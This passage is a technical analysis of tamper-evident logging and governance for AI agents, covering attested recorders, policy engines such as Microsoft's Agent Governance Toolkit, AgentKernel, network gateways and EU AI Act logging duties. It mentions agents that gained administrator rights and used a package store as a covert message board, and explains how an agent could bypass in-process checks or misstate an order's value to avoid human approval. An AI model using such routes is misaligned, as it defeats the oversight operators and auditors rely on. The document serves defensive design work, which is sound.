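3. The recorder passes the hash to the security processor and requests a report. The processor adds its firmware version and a "launch measurement", a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with.
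4. The processor signs the report with a key that is unique to that chip and firmware version.
5. The auditor checks the signature and traces the key's certificates back to AMD's root key, using a copy of the root key obtained in advance.
6. The auditor compares the launch measurement with one computed from the recorder's published code, and checks that the hash matches the random number and the public key.

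The random number shows that the report is new. The launch measurement works like a hash chain over the pages of memory:

measurement(*n*) = SHA-384( measurement(*n* − 1), hash of page *n*, its address, type and permissions )

Changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order gives a different result. The recorder's code must therefore compile to the same bytes every time, or a recorder that nobody has tampered with will fail the check.

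If every check passes, the auditor knows that genuine AMD hardware started this exact program and that the program presented this signing key. The checks don't establish whether the code is correct, what it loaded after starting, or whether someone has broken into it since. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent can pass attestation and later acquire new tools.

The auditor also has to trust AMD to have built the chip without a backdoor, to keep its root keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. They also have to trust whoever houses the machine not to physically attack it. In a cloud, that company usually runs the hypervisor too, so the auditor relies on its staff not to tamper with the running machine, even though the design treats its software as untrusted.

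HANSARD specifies only that the signing keys belong in protected hardware. The recorder's code and its counter need the same protection, because an administrator who could change the code could make the recorder sign false entries.

### Entry 42 is missing

Here are three entries from the refund agent's tool-call channel, each signed by the recorder:

| Number | Refund | Contains the hash of |
|---|---|---|
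| 41 | $40, order 2216 | Entry 40 |
| 42 | $900, order 2217 | Entry 41 |
| 43 | $25, order 2218 | Entry 42 |

If the operator deletes entry 42, an auditor sees the numbers jump from 41 to 43. The operator could hide the gap by renumbering entry 43 and replacing its hash, but this would invalidate the recorder's signature, and the operator cannot create a new signature as long as the key stays inside the hardware. If entry 42 goes missing before it reaches the log, HANSARD raises an alarm as soon as entry 43 arrives.

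The gap shows that an entry is missing, but not what it contained or whether someone deleted it deliberately. As with a plain hash chain, deleting the newest entry leaves no gap, so the auditor needs a published fingerprint that covers that entry.

Sequence numbers don't help detect actions taken through a channel that has no recorder. If a script on the host pays another $900 through the provider's website, the tool-call entries are still numbered 41, 42, 43. The log is the same as if the payment had never happened, so Zhao's proof about unrecorded actions also applies here.

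Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They require the operator to publish a signed "readiness profile" before the system starts, listing the recorded channels and the known unrecorded ones. A court could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. But the operator can only list channels it knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package store as a message board, which nobody had planned. HANSARD's recorder for messages between agents would have missed these posts, though the tool-call recorder could have captured the commands that made them.

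### Grading who caused the harm

A complete record may still not settle who caused a loss. Sardianos and colleagues are especially concerned about "attribution laundering", spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. For example, one of the retailer's two refund agents pays $900 to a stranger, but the other would have paid if the first had not.

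HANSARD would replay the run from the recorded model settings and tool results, leaving out different agents each time. Let *v* be the amount by which leaving out an agent or group lowers the probability of harm. Without A, B pays, so *v*(A) = 0. Without B, A still pays, so *v*(B) = 0. Without either, nobody pays, so *v*(A and B) = 1. HANSARD compares these results in a measure it calls the synergy residual:

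*ρ* = ( *v*(all agents) − sum of *v* for each agent alone ) / *v*(all agents) = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1

A value near 1 means that no single agent was decisive. If A had to approve the refund before B could pay it, removing either agent would have prevented the loss, so *ρ* would be (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1.

HANSARD then reports cause, responsibility and accountability separately. To find the cause, it replays the run without A while holding B to what it actually did, which was nothing. The payment no longer happens, so A is a cause. For responsibility, it uses the Shapley value, a game theory formula that averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be added. For accountability, it traces the chain of delegation to the people or organisations behind the agents and factors in what they could have foreseen and controlled.

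In this example, the Shapley value gives A and B half the responsibility each, although B never paid anyone. This split is hard to defend as a measure of blame. Sardianos and colleagues cite research in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgements of responsibility. They intend HANSARD to provide evidence and measurements rather than verdicts.

The strength of the evidence limits what an investigator may claim:

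| Grade | Evidence | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, with proofs of integrity and completeness | What the recorder captured |
| E2 | E1 plus replays, with the uncertainty stated | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus independent recorders in separate trust domains | Which person or organisation was accountable |

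The operator's preparations before an incident determine the highest grade an investigation can reach. Without sealed recording, the investigation cannot get beyond E0. Recorded channels and provisions for replay make E1 and E2 possible, while E3 also requires standing agreements with other organisations. If the retailer runs every recorder itself, its investigators could at most establish what caused the overpayment, not who was accountable for it.

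This is a sensible safeguard against blaming someone on weak evidence, but nobody has tested the grades or calibrated *ρ*. Companies often run duplicate agents for reliability, and HANSARD's alarms cannot distinguish this from laundering. If a model's provider changes the model without notice, replay may also be impossible, and Sardianos and colleagues would then withhold grade E2.

### No entry, no action

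A gap reveals a deleted entry, but an agent might also act before the recorder has written anything. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes that an action take effect only after its entry is in the log. Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, which they presented in May, mainly certifies that published results came from a real computation, but it can also record agents. It works in four steps.

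1. An outside server signs a first entry that specifies which kinds of action the log must cover, such as tool calls and file writes.
2. When an agent requests one of these actions, a hook between the agent and its tools adds an entry to a hash chain.
3. The hook then releases the action.
4. At the end of the session, the server signs the last hash. It sees only hashes, and the operator never holds its key.

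If nothing can bypass the hook, no listed action can happen without an entry. The log can still record an action that never happened, such as a refund that nobody paid because the harness crashed between steps 2 and 3. An entry written before the action also cannot contain the provider's reply, so the log needs another entry for the result.

K-Veritas is working software, but it does not fully protect the log from the operator. In Keita and Homan's design, the server signs only the first entry and the last hash, so an operator that controls the machine could rewrite the chain before the final signature. They acknowledge that their software cannot withstand a compromised operating system, and plan to add hardware-backed attestation. A recorder in protected hardware that signed each entry before releasing the action would prevent such rewriting as long as the hardware was not compromised.

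### The cost in delay and downtime

Keita and Homan give no figures for the delay. The closest measurement comes from Nian and colleagues' report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records, but does not use protected hardware. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice this, since a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply.

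Protected hardware adds further costs. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and its safety filter in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of protected hardware. Users can verify that the filter ran, but this does not prove that the agent's answer is safe. Verification caught all the simulated tampering with the filter's code, the attestation report and the agent's reply.

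Filtering and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer in protected hardware than on ordinary machines. The paper reports an average of 34%, but its four measurements average 30%. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to create and 5 to check. The protected machine cost $0.192 per hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, largely because the protected area needed more memory. A recorder could avoid most of the attestation delay by attesting once at startup and then signing entries with its own key.

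HANSARD's recorders would be simpler to protect than a whole agent because HANSARD leaves the language models outside the protected hardware. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such hardware to language models as a significant engineering challenge, partly because the models need so much memory.

Downtime may matter more than delay. When a recorder fails, the agent must either stop, which keeps the log complete, or continue without a record. A recorder that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a refund needs all five of HANSARD's recorders and they fail independently, refunds stop for about 3.6 hours a month. The retailer could probably tolerate that, but an agent that shuts down overheating equipment may do more harm by waiting than by acting without a record.

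*Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents, proposes testing such failures by restarting components and interrupting services while an agent works, then counting the calls that were not recorded. The goal is to record every call, but there are no results yet.

A backup recorder would shorten outages, but it must not reuse entry numbers. If it started from an old copy of the counter, the log could contain two different entries numbered 42.

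### False inputs and a blocked recorder

Protected hardware does not prevent the harness from giving the recorder false information. If the harness reports a $90 refund to the recorder and pays $900 by another route, the recorder signs an entry for $90. The recorder should therefore forward the request itself, over an encrypted connection, after checking that it has reached the real provider. Jin and colleagues suggest similar checks for their agent's calls to outside services. The connection needs encryption because the host controls the network and disks that a protected virtual machine uses, as Asad and colleagues explain. Even then, the recorder can log only the provider's reply, which may be wrong.

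The host can also pause the recorder or shut it down, since SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability. The rule in K-Veritas would require the agent to stop too. Without that rule, the agent could continue and leave no gap in the log's numbering, because a stopped recorder assigns no numbers. An operator could also bypass the recorder and send requests directly. The payment provider could prevent this by refusing requests without the recorder's signature.

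Attestation also does not show which machine is on the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's attestation while diverting the data to a compromised one. An attacker could use this method against the retailer's recorder to read customers' complaints. The compromised machine could not sign entries with the genuine recorder's key, so an auditor who checked signatures would still notice false entries.

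### Attacks on the hardware itself

Attacks published in 2026 show that trusted execution environments protect code from the hardware's owner less well than *AI Identity* (2026) suggests. The paper calls these environments the most powerful building block for audit logging and attestation.

A recorder's signatures can't be trusted if someone else obtains its key. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious host could recover a private signing key from a protected virtual machine. With the recorder's key, an operator could hide the deletion of entry 42. AMD released fixes for most affected processors in 2025.

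Attestation reports can also be false. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their attestation keys. An attacker with this secret can forge a report for any firmware version. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described an attack on a much newer AMD chip. The attack let a malicious host change protected memory and pass off altered software as genuine. AMD planned to give server makers the necessary update in December, so an auditor should check that a machine has it before relying on its reports.

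Sequence numbers depend on a counter that never goes backwards. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that attackers can make a processor accept old memory contents as current. In principle, this could return the recorder's counter to 41 and make the recorder issue a second entry 42, although the researchers did not test the attack on a recorder. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and a circuit board that costs less than $200 to build.

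According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, a simple software patch is not feasible, and both chipmakers consider the attack outside what their products are meant to resist. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning to fix an earlier physical attack.

An agent that breaks in over the network cannot install a circuit board, though it could attempt the software attacks if it gained control of the hypervisor. An operator that owns the server can attempt both the hardware and software attacks. Protected hardware therefore defends better against an intruding agent than against a dishonest operator. If the retailer rents its server from a cloud company, it has neither physical access nor control of the hypervisor, but the auditor then has to trust the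 cloud company not to help the retailer.

Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat a colluding recorder within a single trust domain, so they require independent recorders for grade E3.

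## Policy records and control evidence: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and its alternatives

A recorder can show that an agent requested a refund, but not whether the retailer's rules allowed it. Checking that requires a policy record and control evidence, which can be hard to assemble months later, when the rules may have changed several times.

### The record of one blocked refund

Suppose the retailer's finance manager lowers the limit for refunds without approval from $750 to $500 on 1 March. On 5 March, the support agent requests a $620 refund on order 2231. The policy check holds the request, and a supervisor refuses it. A full record has six parts.

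| Part | Entry for this refund | What an auditor learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text and version | Refund rule, version 3, with a hash of its text | The limit was $500 |
| Change history | Finance manager replaced version 2 on 1 March | Someone entitled to change the rule did so |
| Inputs | Support agent, order 2231, $620 | The facts the check used |
| Verdict | 09:41:07, hold, rule "refund-limit" | The check ran, and which rule applied |
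| Approval | 09:50:22, supervisor refused | A person made the final decision |
| Result | No refund call sent | The block worked |

With this record, the auditor can repeat the decision. Under version 3, $620 is above the limit, so the hold was correct. Under version 2, the refund would have gone through, so an auditor who used that version would wrongly report the hold as an error.

The policy check should log a hash of the text it evaluated, because the retailer's software may not be using the version that the retailer published. For example, a server that had not reloaded its rules since February would still apply the $750 limit. The retailer also has to keep the text itself.

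The result is the hardest part to prove, because the record has to show that something did not happen. The harness's log may omit a call that was made, so the payment provider's ledger or a receipt signed by the provider is better evidence.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) puts most of these parts into a signed "governance receipt". Its system, AgentBound, checks each action against the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's rules of conduct, and the target service's description of what the action does. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. The receipt identifies which versions of the permissions, rules and description were used, so an auditor can fetch them and run the decision again.

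In the AgentBound example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the receipt lists human approval as a requirement. Because AgentBound creates the receipt as soon as the evaluation ends, the example does not show whether anyone approved the campaign or whether it ran. The operator needs further entries to record both.

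Repeating a decision shows only that the verdict follows from the recorded inputs. If the harness had reported $62 instead of $620, repeating the decision would give the same wrong verdict, that the refund needed no approval. Kaul and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the policy engine, its keys or the policy store. They have not yet published test results.

### Inputs and versions that are easy to miss

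Most policy engines judge each request separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that this misses harmful sequences of permitted actions, such as two refunds of $450 on the same order. A $500 cap on total refunds per order would stop the second refund. The engine would then use the first refund to decide on the second, so the record of the second decision would have to include the first refund.

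The definition of an action can also change. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial control system from Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, in which customers define their own types of action. If the retailer later overwrote its definition of "refund" to include store credit, nobody could tell what "refund" meant in an old entry. The system therefore never alters a published definition, and each entry points to the version that applied.

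An authorization can become outdated even if nobody edits a rule. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose authority is at version 41. The system authorizes an order under that version and queues it. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the authority moves to version 42. When the order leaves the queue, its version number is out of date, so a final check rejects it before it reaches the broker. A record of policy versions alone would not explain the rejection, since the policy never changed. Shajari tested this kind of rejection only with a simulated broker.

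### How Microsoft's toolkit checks and logs a call

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks agents' actions against an operator's rules. If the retailer used it, the refund request would go through five steps.

1. The toolkit intercepts the tool call before it runs.
2. The policy engine compares the call with the retailer's rules. According to Microsoft, operators can write these in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar.
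3. The engine returns a verdict. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* require the same inputs always to give the same verdict, and an error during evaluation to result in a denial.
4. The toolkit adds a log entry with the time, the agent, the verdict, the matching rule and the previous entry's hash.
5. It adds the entry to a Merkle tree.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists policy evaluation as taking under 0.1 milliseconds. Checking a message between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, mainly because of signatures and network delays.

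Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* lists a log entry field for the matching rule's identifier, but none for the policy's version or hash. If the rule is called "refund-limit" in both versions of the policy, the entry for 5 March does not show whether the limit was $750 or $500. The retailer could add the version and hash to a field for free-form data.

Microsoft's *ADR-0018* describes software that reconstructs the circumstances of a decision afterwards from audit logs, trust scores, policy evaluations and traces. The alternative was to store everything at the moment of decision, which would give a complete record but require every stage of the process to report its data. Reconstruction is easier for developers, but it fails if the operator has deleted one of the sources or, as often happens with traces, kept only a sample.

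The tutorial calls the log tamper-proof, which is too strong. In its simplest form, the log exists only in memory. An optional file store adds a keyed hash to each entry, but in the tutorial's example, the program that writes the log also holds the key. The tutorial suggests publishing the Merkle root for outside auditors, but leaves this to the operator.

Microsoft's *ADR-0017* rejects a blockchain because it would be slow and complex to run. This is a good reason not to put every entry on a blockchain, but a weaker one against publishing an occasional root, as Agent Flight Recorder does.

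### A "governed" agent with no rules

Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit's log records attempts and verdicts, not outcomes. An entry could therefore show that the engine allowed a refund even if the payment provider then failed to pay it.

The engine also allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules, which is a more serious problem for control evidence. Its denial on errors does not help, because it does not treat an empty set of rules as an error. A developer could add the toolkit to an agent and forget the policy files, and the dashboard would still show the agent as "governed".

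Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists other ways this can happen. An operator might leave the toolkit in a permissive mode meant for testing, or register a tool under an unexpected name. For example, a rule for "issue_refund" would not apply if the same tool were registered as "send_credit". Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies anything the rules don't explicitly allow, and provides commands that check which policies are loaded.

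A status display is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard works. The retailer would learn more by submitting a daily test request for a $620 refund on a dummy order. If the log showed anything other than a hold, the safeguard would not be working.

### Why code in the same process can alter or skip the engine

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival design, criticizes Microsoft's policy engine for running as a library inside the agent's own process. Other code in that process can therefore change the rules in memory, skip the check or call a tool directly.

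A malicious plugin could do this, and so could code that the agent writes and runs in the same process, although a language model that only produces text could not do it by itself. The plugin or code might raise the limit to $5,000, let the refund through and then restore the limit to $500. The log would contain a genuine "allow" verdict, and all its hashes would verify.

The toolkit can check for altered code by comparing the current hashes of its source files and most important functions with hashes taken earlier. This would expose a replaced function, but the refund limit is data, so changing it in memory would not change those hashes.

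Microsoft's documentation describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system isolation, and recommends adding containers and network restrictions. A third-party guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, says the project recommends running agents in separate containers.

However, the engine doesn't have to run in the agent's process. Microsoft says the engine keeps no information between requests, so an operator can run it in a "sidecar" container next to the agent or as a separate cloud function. Code in the agent's process could not then change the engine's memory. The criticism therefore applies to the library but not to every way of using the toolkit.

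A sidecar does not stop the agent from skipping the check. If the harness still holds the password for the payment provider, it can send the refund without calling the engine. To prevent this, the operator has to move the password to a component that enforces the verdict and block other network routes to the provider. The operator also has to move the log out of the harness, because otherwise the harness still writes the record of its own checks.

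Some details may have changed since Microsoft wrote these pages. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit Assess* lists release notes for version 4.0, which the limitations page still describes as a future release.

### A separate kernel

AgentKernel puts the checks in a separate layer between the agent and everything it uses. The agent can reach models, tools and stored data only through three connections that this layer controls. An action needs permission from the agent's developer, the operator and the rules for the current context:

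permitted actions = developer's set ∩ operator's set ∩ context's set

Suppose the developer permits the support agent to read orders, issue refunds and email customers, but the retailer permits it only to read orders and issue refunds. After the agent reads a suspicious message, the context rules permit only reading orders and emailing customers. The agent can then only read orders, because that is the only action all three permit.

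Before a tool runs, AgentKernel lists the files and network addresses that the tool may use. It enforces the list on the tool and any programs the tool starts, using eBPF, the Linux feature that AgentSight uses for recording. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares the signed record of what ran with the agent's plan, which can reveal actions that the agent reported but never took.

This is a stronger barrier than a library, but it works only if the agent has no other route. Zou and colleagues leave the operator to ensure this, and they assume that the host's operating system is uncompromised. They also say that operators can embed AgentKernel in the agent's software as a library without weakening the guarantee. That is doubtful, because their own objection to Microsoft's toolkit would apply to an embedded library unless its keys and enforcement were elsewhere. They have not yet published measurements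 of the system's speed or resistance to attack.

### A gateway on the network

Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane places the checks in gateways that carry traffic between the agent and its models and tools. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The paper is by employees of Redpanda, which sells the product, and it presents a demonstration, not an independent test.

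In the demonstration, agents manage investments for several clients. When an agent requests a client's holdings, the gateway, rather than the agent, specifies the client based on the agent's credentials, so a hijacked agent cannot request someone else's portfolio. The agents never hold the model provider's key, so they cannot bypass the gateway to reach the model. The gateways and message system record each step, including any human approval.

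Orders above a set value go to a person for approval. Akidau and colleagues argue that an agent cannot avoid this by misreporting an order's value, because the infrastructure applies the threshold after the agent has made its recommendation. But the infrastructure takes that value from the recommendation itself, where it is the agent's estimate. With a $10,000 threshold, an agent that described a $40,000 order as worth $4,000 could get it through without approval. To prevent this, the gateway would have to calculate the value itself from the number of shares and the market price, and the paper does not describe such a step.

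The paper calls the resulting record tamper-proof, but its threat model assumes that the gateways, message system, identity provider, record store and their administrators can be trusted. Akidau and colleagues state that the design defends against the agent, not against a compromised platform operator or someone who writes an overly permissive policy.

| Where the check runs | Who could alter the rules or the log | How an agent might avoid the check |
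|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's engine as a library | Any code in the agent's process | Skip the engine or call the tool directly |
| Microsoft's engine as a sidecar | Administrators of the containers | Use passwords that the harness still holds |
| AgentKernel | Anyone who controls the host's operating system | Find a route outside the three connections |
| Redpanda's gateways | Administrators of the platform | Find a route outside the gateways |

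The last three options can produce reliable control evidence when the agent misbehaves or its harness has a fault, but none of them protects the record from an operator that runs the whole system.

### Evidence attached to a code commit

When agents write software, the operator can check their work before deploying it, as well as checking each tool call before it runs. Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signed evidence for this purpose in *Agentic process evidence*. They work at JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in July.

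Suppose a coding agent changes the program that enforces the retailer's refund limit. The commit (the saved code changes) shows which lines changed, but not which model wrote them or what instructions it had. Agentic Process Evidence adds this information in five steps.

1. A collector logs each agent session that contributed to the change, including prompts, tool calls and results.
2. When someone commits the code, the collector uploads the logs to a registry.
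3. It signs a statement that identifies the commit, the hash of each log, the harness and the person responsible.
4. Before deployment, a gate fetches the statement, checks the signature, confirms that it refers to the right commit and recomputes the log hashes.
5. The gate applies the operator's rules, such as a list of approved models. It blocks deployment if the statement is missing or fails a check.

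GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so the evidence check has to report a failure when it finds no evidence. In the general format, the names of human reviewers and the policies given to the agent are optional fields, so a gate that tested only for the mandatory fields could accept a change that nobody had reviewed.

Some rules, such as "follow the architecture guidelines", require judgement. For these, an AI model or classifier reads the logs and signs a separate statement of its findings. The signature shows which evaluator reached the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong.

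The main weakness is that the collector can miss a session. If three sessions contributed to the commit and the collector recorded only two, the statement will list two logs and still pass every check. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge this limit and require the collector's signing key and log store to be out of the agent's reach.

An intruder with administrator rights, like those the agents gained over Artifactory in July, could delete session logs from a registry. The gate would then block the change, because it could no longer check the hashes. An intruder who also had the signing key could forge evidence that the gate would accept. The paper describes the components but does not report on the system in operation.

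### Who checks the governance system

A governance system can fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also found a set of alerts that no program was evaluating. In both cases, a disconnected component looked the same as a working one because the software treated the absence of reported problems as a sign that everything was working.

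The operator can guard against this by requiring positive evidence, such as a report of how many entries the verifier checked and when it finished. The operator could also plant an altered entry in a test log every day and investigate if the verifier fails to flag it.

Governance systems also run their own automated agents, for example to send evidence to customers. Oswal and Cadeddu make theirs follow the same rules as customers' agents, with the same identity checks, logging and emergency stop. This removes a privileged route around the controls, though they concede that a company doesn't fix a flawed control by applying it to itself.

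Delaying signatures to save time creates another weakness. If the system signs each log entry before returning a verdict, requests have to queue, because each entry depends on the one before. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster method that saves the entry, returns the verdict and signs the entry shortly afterwards. Until the entry is signed, someone with access to it could change it without leaving evidence, so the operator should limit and monitor the delay.

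They also acknowledge that their log, like other signed logs, does not stop an operator with access to the database and the signing service from rewriting it. A customer with an earlier export could detect the change.

Dividing the system into more components does not solve this. Shajari's design, for example, separates the evidence about an agent, the calculation of its authority and the enforcement of the result. These are logical functions, and one company could run all of them on the same server. Even on separate servers, they would not be independent if they shared any of the following:

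- **An administrator.** Someone who manages both the approval service and the log can invent an approval and make the log match.
- **Infrastructure.** If every component relies on the same sign-in system, an intruder who controls it can impersonate the supervisor to all of them.
- **A data source.** If the policy engine and the later audit both take the refund amount from the same faulty database, they will agree on the wrong figure.

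The retailer could reduce the problem by giving a different organisation control of at least one record, which should cover the policy as well as the actions. Suppose the retailer still had the $750 limit on 5 March and paid the $620 refund without approval. It could later write a $500 limit, date it 1 March and blame the agent's vendor for ignoring the retailer's rules. If the retailer had to send its accountant a hash of every new version of the policy on the day it took effect, the accountant would have no hash from 1 March that matched the backdated rule.

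## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the standards being written for them

Operators can choose whether to adopt signed receipts or a recorder in protected hardware, but the EU's 2024 AI Act makes logging compulsory for AI systems in certain sensitive uses. The Act sets out what the logs are for and how long companies must keep them, but it does not require any protection against a company editing its own logs. Standards bodies are still working out the details.

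### Which agents the law covers

The Act doesn't mention AI agents by name, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. Its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether an agent is one depends on how a company uses it. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover, such as a lift.

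The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 probably would too, because OpenAI was testing them on a hacking benchmark rather than supplying them for a listed use.

Suppose the retailer also rents an agent that reads job applications, scores each one from 0 to 100 and recommends whom to reject. Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, but not those that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work. An agent that scores applicants would therefore be unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

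The vendor that supplies this agent is its "provider", and the retailer is its "deployer". If the retailer had built the agent itself on a general-purpose model, the retailer would be both, and nobody else would have a duty to keep the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The new regulation took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

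Under Article 111(2), the Act's logging duties generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sold its screening agent in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design afterwards might have no duty to add logging in December.

### The log of one job application

Four articles divide the work between the vendor and the retailer.

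| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

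Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events that serve three purposes. The events must help to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. For application 318, a log that served these purposes might look like this:

| 3 February 2028 | Event | What a reader could learn |
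|---|---|---|
| 09:12:04 | Agent opens the application, using model version 7 and job criteria version 2 | Whether the vendor has changed the system |
| 09:12:11 | Agent gives a score of 41, citing a 14-month career gap, and recommends rejection | Whether the agent marks down parents who return to work |
| 09:40:30 | Recruiter confirms 30 rejections at once without opening any application | Whether staff really review the recommendations |
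| 09:41:02 | Agent emails the rejection | Whether the agent carried out the decision |

The Act does not require these particular entries. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For recruitment systems, Article 12 requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

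A vendor could argue that a much thinner log is enough, such as "318, processed, rejected". That log would show how many people the agent rejected but not why, so nobody could use it to investigate discrimination. This would be a weak reading of Article 12, but the vendor of a recruitment system assesses its own compliance before selling it and doesn't need an outside body's approval.

### What happens if someone edits the log

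Suppose the applicant complains, and the retailer then replaces the 09:40:30 entry with 30 separate approvals spread over an hour. None of the four articles requires a hash chain, a signature or an outside copy that would expose the change.

Other parts of the Act help a little. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. That may lead a vendor to protect the log from intruders, but not from the retailer's own administrators, who are authorised. The Act also sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. This gives the retailer a reason not to falsify the log, but an authority may have no way to find out if it does.

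A Help Net Security writer who is building a tool that signs agents' logs argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it unnoticed. That goes too far, because other records may support the log. For instance, the rejection email in the applicant's inbox confirms the last entry, though not the score or the recruiter's review. The writer also claims that any system meets Article 12's aim if it signs each action with a key the agent doesn't hold and chains the signatures together. But signing doesn't ensure that a log is complete, and a signed log that omitted the scores would be of little use for finding discrimination.

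The division between provider and deployer could partly guard against tampering. If the vendor hosts the agent and sends the retailer a copy of the log every evening, neither company can rewrite the other's copy, and an authority could compare the two sets of entries for 3 February. But the Act does not require two copies. Each company has to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a retailer that never receives them may have nothing to keep. Both companies may also want to hide the same fault, since both could face a claim.

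The applicant is in the weakest position. Articles 19 and 26 leave the logs with the companies, and none of the four articles gives her access to them. She can request her personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but she depends on the retailer or the vendor to supply it.

The log may also be deleted before the applicant knows she needs it. A company must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. But a company that kept them for only six months could delete the entries for application 318 in August 2028. If a journalist revealed in September that the agent penalised career gaps, the applicant could no longer use the log to show that this had happened to her.

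Breaching the logging duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Two standards for AI logs

Companies usually rely on technical standards to turn broad duties like these into engineering requirements. Two standards address AI logging directly: ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and prEN 18229-1, a draft (hence "prEN") from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

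Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. A vendor can comply in another way but must then show that its method is good enough.

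| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Final draft in June 2026 | Draft out for comment since 28 May 2026 |
| Forecast European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |
| Main subject | What logging systems can record and how | Which events providers must log under the Act |

If the forecasts hold, vendors will have about six months between publication of the European standards and the December 2027 deadline. The presumption of conformity also depends on citation in the Official Journal, which could come after publication. The first standard that the European bodies approved for the Act covers quality management, not logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

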